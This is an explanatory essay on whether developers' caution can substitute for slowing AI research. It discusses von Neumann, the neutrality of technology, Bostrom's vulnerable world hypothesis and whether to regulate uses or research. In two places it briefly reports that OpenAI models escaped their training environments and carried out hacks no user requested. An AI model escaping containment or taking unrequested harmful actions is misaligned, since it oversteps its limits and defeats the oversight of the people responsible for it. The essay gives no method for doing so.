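# Controlling technology's harms through developers' caution and deployment choices, or by slowing research

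## The argument and its premises

The caution argument is a common reply to calls for slowing a technology. Its proponents say that every technology does some good and some harm, and that the amount of harm depends on how carefully developers build and release it and how people use it. They conclude that research need not slow down. Physicists and statesmen argued over versions of this argument in the atomic age, and since about 2025 the dispute has mostly concerned artificial intelligence. "Caution" here means whatever a developer does to lower risk at a given level of capability, such as testing a system, adding safeguards, securing it against theft or withholding it from customers. "Slowing" means any measure that delays new capabilities.

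The everyday form of the argument is an analogy. The Daily News' *Don't slow down AI innovation* (2026), a column by John Stossel, says that mobile phones and the internet made Stossel's life easier and that AI may enrich it more. Donald Trump gave a shorter version in September 2026, insisting that AI would bring "more good than bad", as Hagstrom (2026) reported in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*. Others emphasise the user's role. Ken Purnell, an educational neuroscientist whom Roberts (2026) interviewed in *The real AI risk isn't what you think*, supports stronger safeguards but thinks that keeping people from surrendering their judgement to AI is a bigger challenge. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* argues that the choices that matter belong to everyone, and that scientists have a special responsibility for them because they are closest to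 the technology.

Trump was responding to a proposal from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had asked companies and countries days earlier to coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI soon supported the proposal, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. Huang called the choice between speed and safe products "a false choice" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

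### Four premises and two conclusions

People who use the argument seldom state all of it. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. Every technology has advantages and disadvantages.
2. The size of the harm depends on choices about how to design, release and use the technology.
3. People can make those choices well enough at the present pace, and will.
4. Slowing research gives up benefits without improving the choices.

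People use the same name for two different conclusions. The weak claim is that a technology does less harm when people handle it carefully. The strong claim is that caution is enough, so slowing research is unnecessary. Premises 1 and 2 are easy to accept, but they support only the weak claim.

Let H(c, v) be the expected harm from a technology, where c is the care people take and v is the speed at which new capabilities arrive. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that H falls as c rises. It leaves open how H changes with v, and whether c itself depends on v, as it would if testers needed months that a faster schedule did not give them. Careful drivers crash less often than careless ones at any speed, but speed limits are still useful. The strong claim also requires that people will take enough care at today's v to bring H down to an acceptable level, which is premise 3, and that the disadvantages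 of a lower v would outweigh its benefits, which is roughly premise 4. The match with premise 4 is only rough because a lower v might reduce H even if developers took no more care than before, by giving everyone else longer to adapt.

Trump's phrase, "more good than bad", has the same gap, because it is a forecast of a technology's overall effect. A technology can do more good than bad at full speed and still do better at a slower pace, so a good overall effect does not show that full speed is best.

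Some people who accept the first two premises still support slowing. Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI at Victoria University of Wellington, told Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, that AI has many good uses and that naive use brings a real risk of unintended consequences. These claims match premises 1 and 2 almost word for word. Lensen also said, "I would love to see a global agreement to slow AI development happen", though he doubted that current geopolitics would allow one.

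The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which can fail in two ways. A developer may sincerely want to prevent a harm but not know how, or may know how but find the remedy too expensive while rivals press ahead. The premise also doesn't specify what counts as "well enough". Society could tolerate many bad choices about phones and correct them afterwards, but the analogy carries over to AI only if AI's worst failures leave the same room for correction. Some of the people closest to the work doubt that the premise holds now. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, in a statement that Sloan (2026) quotes in *Pacing consensus*, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, goes further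 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), arguing that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

The disagreement about premise 4 is more direct. Slowing research does give up benefits, or at least postpone them, and few advocates of slowing deny this, but they dispute the size of the loss. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei told a conference in September 2026 that companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the value that existing AI could yield. The figure is a guess, but if it is anywhere near right, a great deal of benefit would still be available even if research stopped. Opponents of the premise also reject its other half, that slowing would not improve the choices. In "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement quoted by Reece (2026), employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories asked for "the option to buy time"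 to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. Neither statement proves that people would use the time well, but an advocate of the strong claim has to argue that they would not, because listing AI's benefits doesn't address this point.

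People often use the same slogans for a different argument, that stopping or substantially slowing AI is politically infeasible. The Heritage Foundation's *AI* says that the economic, military and geopolitical incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI development, though states can still steer it. In *What do we want from AI?*, Robert Fisher of the University of Edinburgh similarly judges that too many factors are in play to slow deployment much or for long, and so turns to 18 principles or goals for what AI should be. If that is correct, caution is the only option left, whether or not it is enough. Someone can accept this argument and still think premise 3 is false, because the argument leaves open whether slowing would reduce the harm if it were possible.

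### The stages of a technology's life and the kinds of slowing

Caution and slowing both act at particular stages of a technology's life. Researchers find out what is possible and how to do it, and developers turn those findings into a working system. The core of AI development is training, in which computers use large amounts of data to adjust a model's numerical parameters until it performs well. The developer then uses the finished model within its own organisation, which is called internal deployment. It may later release the model to outsiders, who may use it for purposes the developer did not foresee.

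With most consumer products, these stages come more or less in order, and the product has little effect on the public before release. AI differs in two ways. First, developers use their models to help make the next ones, so internal deployment feeds back into research. Amodei, in a passage that Lifland quotes, notes that AI companies have for years had models write code for filtering data and improve the efficiency of calculations on their chips. Second, AI can cause harm too early for care at the point of release to prevent it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI models got out of their training environments and carried out two hacks.

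Proposals for slowing research differ in what they would hold up. A pause halts capability research, which is work that makes systems able to do more, for a set time or until some condition is met. In *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, the campaign group PauseAI asks for an international agreement to stop developing frontier systems, the most capable ones, until there is clear consensus that people can build and govern them safely. Work on narrow systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis would continue. The British minister Liz Kendall had objected that a pause would let other nations exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. That is a serious objection to Britain stopping alone, which PauseAI says it does not propose. For an international pause, the question is whether other countries would join and comply.

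Pacing means slowing capability research without halting it, so that safety research can keep up. Safety research makes a system of a given ability less likely to cause harm. Pachocki had pacing in mind when he hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards. Ways to pace research include capping the computing power used for AI research and making developers wait before they use a new model to build its successor.

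A ban on one line of research leaves neighbouring lines open. Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, proposes such a ban. According to UnHerd (2026), it calls for government controls to prohibit the development of superintelligent systems.

How much a measure delays dangerous capabilities depends heavily on which stage of development it slows. The AI Futures Project modelled a six-week delay to one pretraining run, the long first phase of training, while the rest of the company's research continued. Lifland reports that, in the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later, but thinks this figure is slightly too low.

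Delayed release, the measure that companies cite most readily, slows deployment rather than research. Meta held back its Muse agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, for several months to make it safe and secure, and Zuckerberg offered this as proof that a laboratory can act without waiting for others. The delay was real caution, but Meta already had the capability, and keeping it from customers did not in itself postpone the next one. Huang's advice that a company should "pause" when it notices an unsafe product is similar, since it concerns fixing a product. The Muse case therefore supports the weak claim well enough, but it provides no evidence about the pace of research, because nothing in it required that pace to change. A long enough delay could slow research indirectly by cutting the revenue that pays for it, though a company that keeps using the held-back model internally retains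 some of its benefit for research.

### Von Neumann's version of 1955

*Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) wrote for *Fortune* magazine, is the fullest early statement of the argument. Von Neumann had contributed to the work on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos and by then sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He expected cheap nuclear energy, automation, faster communications and deliberate control of the climate, and he thought they all raised the same problem. Earlier industrial growth had eased its tensions by spreading over more territory and into larger political units, but he argued that technology's effects now reached across the whole earth, which left no room to spread further.

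Von Neumann's essay states the first two premises in strong form. He wrote that technology is "neutral all through" and supplies means of control for any purpose. Even nuclear weapons belong to a family of techniques that includes useful ways of releasing energy, and any scheme for improving the climate would rest on knowledge that could also be used for climatic warfare. He concluded, as people who call technology neutral today seldom do, that the danger is "intrinsic" to technological power and can't be eliminated by removing one especially wicked invention. He also held that the more useful a technique could be, the more it can destabilise.

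He then rejected the idea of inhibiting particular technologies. The branches of technology and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined, he argued, that in the long run only ending all technological progress would work. Useful and harmful techniques also lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". He cited military secrecy as evidence, since governments had worked hard to keep classified science apart from open science and the separation lasted perhaps half a decade. A division into useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within ten years. Because harmful techniques have military uses, any country that broke a ban would gain by it, so the ban would have to be enforced worldwide. An authority able to do that would be a sign that the world had already solved its international problems. His most important objection was that prohibition ran against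 the ethos of the industrial age. He thought people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

The remaining options were abolishing war, which he preferred but did not count on, and "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought safety could only be relative, and that it lay in "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgment".

Von Neumann hoped that day-to-day judgment would be good enough, but he never argued that it would be, so his position is bleaker than it first sounds. He based his hope on the human species having come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble". He also warned that most first guesses about how a new technology will transform society turn out wrong, as did his own guess that energy might be free within a few decades. The post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes Scott Alexander,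 who read the essay's ending as the smartest man in the world admitting that he was not sure what to do.

The essay also differs from the modern argument on speed. Von Neumann attributed the crisis to "the rapidity of progress" and its likely acceleration, and asked whether people could adjust fast enough. A reader who accepts that diagnosis has a reason to want slower progress, if it is achievable. His case against inhibiting technology applies mainly to permanent bans. He allowed that with military secrets "even a few years' gain may be important", but objected that a separation of useful from harmful technology would have to last. Most of the 2026 proposals for pausing or pacing seek a gain of some years for safety research and building institutions, so the half-decade he counted as failure might count as success for them. His point about enforcement is harder to answer, because a country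 gains by breaking a temporary agreement just as it does by breaking a permanent one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) states premise 2 for AI in particular. Amodei writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and by the societies that govern it. He contrasts this with a view of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On his account, whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Amodei names particular safeguards, whereas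 von Neumann offered only patience and judgment. Amodei is also much more hopeful about his remedies than von Neumann was, but he still argues for slowing down.

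## Whether a technology is neutral until someone uses it

Von Neumann called technology neutral, and many people who make the caution argument today agree with him. They reason that if only the use of a technology can be good or bad, society should control its use and leave research alone. Philosophers call the underlying view the value-neutrality thesis. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), defines it as the claim that technology is morally and politically neutral, and that only its uses have moral or other value. Someone can use a knife to commit murder or to peel an orange for a starving person, and on this view it makes no sense to praise or blame the knife.

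Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis that a technology is neutral until someone uses it, but the thesis remains popular with engineers and the general public. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who gives the example of GPS, which has its origins in nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Ball, in *The dangerous myth of ‘neutral’ technology*, thinks people who would never openly defend the thesis still imply it when they call a technology "dual use".

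### Pitt's defence

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of the thesis in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). Pitt's version is that technological artifacts do not contain values or have values embedded in them. By a value he means someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Miller reconstructs the argument from two premises:

1. If artifacts contain values in more than a trivial sense, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
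2. It is not possible to do so.

The conclusion is that artifacts either contain no values or contain them only trivially.

Pitt's main target was a story about bridges in Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who planned much of modern New York, deliberately had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses. Poor and Black people, who mostly travelled by bus, would have trouble reaching the public park at Jones Beach. Historians have since disputed the story, though philosophers still use it as a thought experiment. Pitt asks Winner's supporters to point to the racism on the plans. The plans give the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, and he argues that nothing shows that either number expresses a value. Pitt sees bricks and stones in the bridge itself, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they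 weigh.

The serious challenge behind the mockery is that people who call a bridge racist may just be speaking figuratively about the person who planned it. Pitt accepts that a concrete ceiling in a way reflects its engineers' values, because they weigh cost against safety when they choose how to cast it. But he thinks saying so adds nothing, since every human decision reflects values. He also worries that people who blame machines will excuse themselves. Miller replies that calling technology neutral can also be an excuse, as when arms dealers avoid responsibility by saying they only supply neutral tools.

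### Values in materials, functions and political arrangements

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. Against the first, he argues that values can shape an artifact without anyone noticing, and that they are often effective for that reason. Many city benches, for example, have high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on them, and most passers-by don't notice this. Against the second, he proposes that an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The bench would no longer clearly meet the last condition if the bars also helped elderly people to stand up.

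Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that artifacts last. People can change their minds about a decision while the thing they built keeps it in effect. The original designers of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system.

Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but not with his argument for it. Experts may be able to identify a value that most people overlook, just as a programmer can find things in code that others can't, so the existence of hidden values doesn't refute Pitt's first premise. Heyndels instead disputes the assumption that artifacts are merely physical objects. A description of a hammer's mass and shape leaves out what the hammer is for, and without knowing that, nobody can say whether it is good or broken. Historians can learn what an artifact is for by examining its designers'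 intentions, and sociologists can discover functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's role in strengthening a tribe's identity.

On this account, an artifact embodies a bad value when its designers had a bad purpose and most users carry out that purpose. Its value can change if people start using it differently. Heyndels also counts harmful functions that nobody intended, and cites Miller's example of an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's.

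Pitt could accept nearly all of these facts. If a historian proves that a planner wanted to keep poor people off a beach, Pitt would say that this value belongs to the planner alone. Heyndels concedes that the values in artifacts ultimately derive from human intentions or from culpable ignorance. Much of the remaining disagreement is about where to locate the value, but the argument for caution depends instead on whether a design makes some outcomes more likely before users have made any choices. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, interpret the neutrality thesis roughly as the claim that a design alone gives no reason to expect results that accord with a value. A sea dike seems to be a counterexample, because its design gives us strong reason to expect fewer floods.

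Heyndels points out, however, that Pitt claims artifacts *cannot* embody values, so one possible counterexample is enough to refute him. Many other technologies could still be neutral. Even a conclusive argument about benches or sea dikes would leave open whether any particular AI model embodies a value.

Winner was interested in power, and he described two ways in which artifacts can have politics. One is that a design can settle a dispute within a community, whether or not anyone intends it to. For example, researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Because each machine cost more than $50,000, it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.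 Winner knew of nobody who claimed the developers had planned this.

The other way is that a technology requires, or at least strongly favours, a particular arrangement of power. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb, which he thought needed a strict, centralised chain of command under any government, because unpredictable control would be too dangerous. He was more cautious about most other cases. Advocates of solar power, for instance, said that it was compatible with democracy, not that it required it. *On Guns and other Devices* gives an older example from feudal Japan, where the upper class learned swordsmanship from childhood, but an untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai. Guns therefore threatened samurai much more than commoners, even though either could use them. The Tokugawa government collected the guns and took control of the gun makers, apparently for fear of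 where the weapons might end up.

### Neutrality, mixed use and user control

When people call a technology neutral, they often conflate three claims: that it has no moral value in itself, that it has both good and bad uses, and that its users decide whether the good or the harm prevails. Only the third claim would justify leaving research alone and relying on careful use, but people tend to argue for one of the first two and then assume that the third follows.

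A simple model shows why it doesn't. Suppose N people have a technology, and each does an average amount of harm s through ordinary, well-meant use. A fraction q of them also misuse it, and each misuser does further damage D. The total harm is

N × (s + qD).

Neutrality and mixed use are compatible with any values of N, s, q and D. User control is plausible only if ordinary use does little harm and users' choices can keep the damage from misuse low. Users mostly affect q. Unless they give the technology up, they may have little influence over s or D, which depend heavily on its design. N depends on how widely the developer releases the technology.

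For a kitchen knife, s is close to zero, and an attacker can reach only a few people. User control roughly holds for knives, which may be why they are a popular example.

Leaded petrol did its harm in ordinary use. From the 1920s, refiners added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking, and cars released the lead in their exhaust. Lead damages children's developing brains. A considerate driver released about as much lead from each litre as a reckless one, even though the additive had no moral value in Pitt's sense and people used the fuel for good purposes such as driving to hospital. The harm ended because governments phased out leaded petrol and refiners found other ways to prevent knocking. Refrigerators had a similar problem. According to *On Guns and other Devices*, their coolant gas damaged the ozone layer, and an international treaty obliged manufacturers to replace it.

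Users may keep causing a harm even when they know about it. An essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies discusses an argument by the philosopher David Morrow, who defines a neutral technology as one that can have bad consequences only if people have vicious preferences or decent users act in ignorance. Modern fishing equipment is not neutral by this definition. It makes large catches cheaper, which gives every crew a reason to take more fish, and together the crews can destroy a stock that they all want to preserve. The essay objects that a fisherman who understands the problem deserves some of the blame. Perhaps he does, but blaming him leaves the incentive in place. The essay also notes that technology can help prevent such harms, since cheaper monitoring makes agreements easier to enforce.

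Nuclear weapons have very few users and an enormous D. Their defenders say they deter war, so mixed use arguably applies. User control has also held up, in the sense that no state has used one in war since 1945. But leaders' choices depended partly on the hardware. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that missile submarines helped stabilise the Cold War because an attacker could not expect to destroy them all, so the victim could always retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other was about to.

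An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and it may take harmful ones that no user requested, as OpenAI's models did in the two hacks of summer 2026. Pitt denies that bridges have values because they make no decisions, and he thinks that decisions involve ranking options. Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that this account of values counts against him when applied to AI agents, because agents do rank options. They also present evidence from text-based games, in which agents with a model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one.

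*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues instead that AI systems remain tools with externally set purposes, and that calling them agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and deploy them. But users aren't in control on either view. An agent would make its own decisions, and if the results come mainly from design decisions, as *AI Narrative Breakdown* holds, developers have more influence than users. This is a good reason to develop AI carefully, and it counts against any version of the caution argument that leaves safety to users.

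### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers technologies that could be disastrous even if nearly everyone behaved well. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

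Bostrom's main thought experiment starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb.

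Szilard might have tried to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the United States had banned nuclear physics, students would have wondered about the reason, and some would have worked it out. Foreign scientists would have made the discovery independently. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Before long somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. This is a case of harm through availability, because many cities would be lost even if almost everyone behaved well.

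Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

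Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. Making people better behaved would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology, so Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of potential attackers saves civilisation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. That range covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, halving the number removes about a tenth of the risk, and if it spans six, about a twentieth. This is consistent with Bostrom's estimate that halving the number would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

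Easily made bombs are only one kind of vulnerability. A technology might give powerful states a strong incentive to attack first, or reward millions of people for doing slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as could happen if global warming were much worse. It might also carry a hidden danger. Scientists expected the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had misunderstood the role of one form of lithium. Bostrom notes that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation rather than the earlier one that ruled out a nuclear explosion setting fire to the atmosphere.

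He calls greater caution and more risk assessment "a weak and limited strategy". One developer's caution does essentially nothing about a weapon that anyone can make or a harm that millions of people cause together. It can help with a hidden danger, if less careful developers don't follow soon afterwards.

One objection is that the hypothesis may be false. Bostrom considers this an open question, though he thinks confidence that it is false would be unreasonable. The glass-and-metal bomb is physically impossible, and two centuries of rapid invention without a black ball are at least some evidence that black balls are rare. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because if a civilisation had destroyed itself completely, nobody would be left to record it. The hypothesis also includes no date, so a black ball that arrives in a thousand years would make it true but give people little reason to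 slow research now.

Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to such scenarios, and warns against relying too much on governance. That warning applies with some force to Bostrom's remedies, which are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software and officials watch for signs of an attack. He calculates that this system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He acknowledges that his remedies could have very serious disadvantages but says almost nothing about them. A government with that much power might do terrible damage, so anyone who uses the hypothesis to justify the system needs to compare that risk with the risk the system is meant to reduce.

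### What is left for delay and redesign

Bostrom favours holding back particular lines of research, but he thinks that stopping research in general is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. One line he would hold back is the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but also make bombs easier to build. The method is as neutral as a knife in Pitt's sense, but Bostrom still has a reason to discourage it. He also thinks a short delay can help even if every dangerous technology will arrive eventually, especially if protective technologies come first. A new technology may need rare equipment and expertise, so screening the staff of a few laboratories could reduce the danger while others prepare defences. Delay helps much less if attack will always be easier than defence.

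Rejecting neutrality doesn't by itself support slower research either. Miller argues that if an artifact embodies evil, as the gas chambers of the Nazi death camps did, people should not build it even under extreme pressure. This is a reason never to build such an artifact, rather than a reason to slow research. Most objectionable designs are less extreme, and people can often change them. Winner describes how disabled Americans in the 1970s drew attention to buses, buildings and pavements that excluded them from public life, and how engineers then began to redesign many of these things.

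*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes redesigning AI to give priority to "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, over agents that make decisions on people's behalf. It also cites a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting to change it. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, already assists researchers in this way. Such systems might preserve many of AI's scientific benefits, and research on them could continue at full speed. But a company that adopted this redesign would still have to slow one kind of capability research, its work on agents.

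In his essay, Winner distinguishes the decision whether to adopt a technology at all from later decisions about its features. He argues that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit then fix the early choices in place. If that is true of AI, introducing it more slowly could give people longer to choose a design while they can still easily change it, although they would be choosing before they had much experience of what it does.

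## Regulating uses rather than research

People who reject the neutrality thesis may still think that the law should leave research alone. Legislators usually hear the caution argument as a proposal to regulate products and uses while letting researchers carry on. Under this policy, regulators act where a technology reaches patients, borrowers or drivers, because they can see there what it does and whom it might hurt. The policy rests on the assumptions that a technology does little harm before people use it and that regulators who wait until then will still be in time.

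### Motors, blenders and cars

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, explained the distinction between a technology and its applications to a US Senate forum in December 2023. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he calls Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor a technology, and a blender or an electric car that contains one an application. Motors have so many uses that regulators can't sensibly weigh their risks in general, but they can assess the risks of a blender. For AI, Ng draws the line at the point where a system gets its first user. A model that a company is still testing in its data centre is technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers build it into software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis.

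Ng was objecting to a White House executive order that treated the amount of computation used to develop a model as a measure of its risk. He compares this to regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so he would regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors. He wants stricter rules for applications that could kill people and for companies with a wide reach, since a chatbot with 100 million users can do far more harm than a research project with 100.

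Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company, took a similar view. In 2021 he said he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*. In April 2023, after an open letter asked laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, he and Ng discussed it in public. LeCun supported rules for products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development, because he thought this would only hold back the knowledge that makes technology safer. The first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and they became safer as the dangers became clear. He expected AI to develop the same way, with companies trying a product on a small scale and withdrawing it if it did real harm, while research continued.

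However, LeCun called OpenAI's work on GPT-4 product development rather than research, because the company no longer revealed how its models worked and was building something to sell. Ng would class a model under test as technology, which he thought regulators should leave alone. LeCun's description of product development would also cover much of what the leading AI companies do, although he too wanted regulators to act only on what reaches the public.

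Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had earlier proposed much the same policy in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (Etzioni, 2018). He recommended leaving AI research alone and regulating applications in fields such as transport, medicine and politics through existing agencies. His reasons were partly practical, since research goes on all over the world and nobody can define AI precisely enough to write a law about it. He also thought that an AI's owner, operator or builder should answer for the harm it causes, and that nobody should escape blame by saying "the AI did it".

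Etzioni's first guideline is "Don't weaponize AI", which he explains as a rule against creating AI-enabled killing machines, rather than one that lets people build them and then regulates their use. Weapons are an easy case because their purpose is harm, but the exception shows that he put some limits on what people may build.

Ng still held his position in August 2026. Buntz (2026) reported in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that, at a conference in Las Vegas, Ng acknowledged AI's cybersecurity risks but accused prominent laboratories of spreading fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the stage, distrusted the companies for a different reason. He said industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that regulation is like a car's brakes, when it is more like the steering wheel. If Hinton is right, some rules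 have to apply while developers are still choosing what to build.

### The argument from slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed case for concentrating on use. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations adopt those products. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but safety concerns limited how fast developers could expand the driving at each stage.

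Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and that the speed of progress in methods is therefore "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society. In the notation of the first section, expected harm H would depend very little on v, the speed at which new capabilities arrive, because organisations adopt them at their own pace. They approve of regulators' emphasis on use, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers.

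It also places the main defences against misuse outside the model. A criminal using AI for phishing may ask it to find people's public profiles and then write a persuasive email. Each request looks innocent, and the model has no information that distinguishes a fraudster from a marketing department. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which also work against phishing emails written by people.

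AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first aligning it. Early adoption figures are ambiguous. Forty percent of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20 percent within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost much more than access to a chatbot, and that many of those adults may use AI for very little of the day.

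*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a later essay by the same two authors, narrows the argument. They explain that slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They add that attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital may need years to fit AI into its work, but a person who wants to break into its computers can start the day the tool appears. The speed of progress may therefore matter a good deal for misuse, because it affects how long defenders have to prepare.

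AI developers are also quick to adopt their own models. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. The measure is the company's own and does not assess the quality of the output, but it suggests that OpenAI took less than forty years to reorganise its work around the technology.

Narayanan takes this possibility seriously. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, he called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will look for early signs of it. In their first tests, AI agents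 were asked to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers they wrote. *The missing quadrant* criticises AI executives and the industry's strongest critics for paying too little attention to institutions. It treats preserving the status quo as a poor goal, but says that slowing change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". That statement is mainly about limits on adoption, so it does not endorse a pause in research, though it gives time more weight than the 2025 essay did.

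### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a distinction similar to Ng's. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and researchers must still obey other EU laws.

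The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, classified AI almost entirely by use. It banned a few practices and put heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. ChatGPT was released while legislators were negotiating over the draft, and it had no single use by which they could classify it. France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 that the Act should regulate applications and not the technology itself, but the final Act also puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, regardless of how their customers use them.

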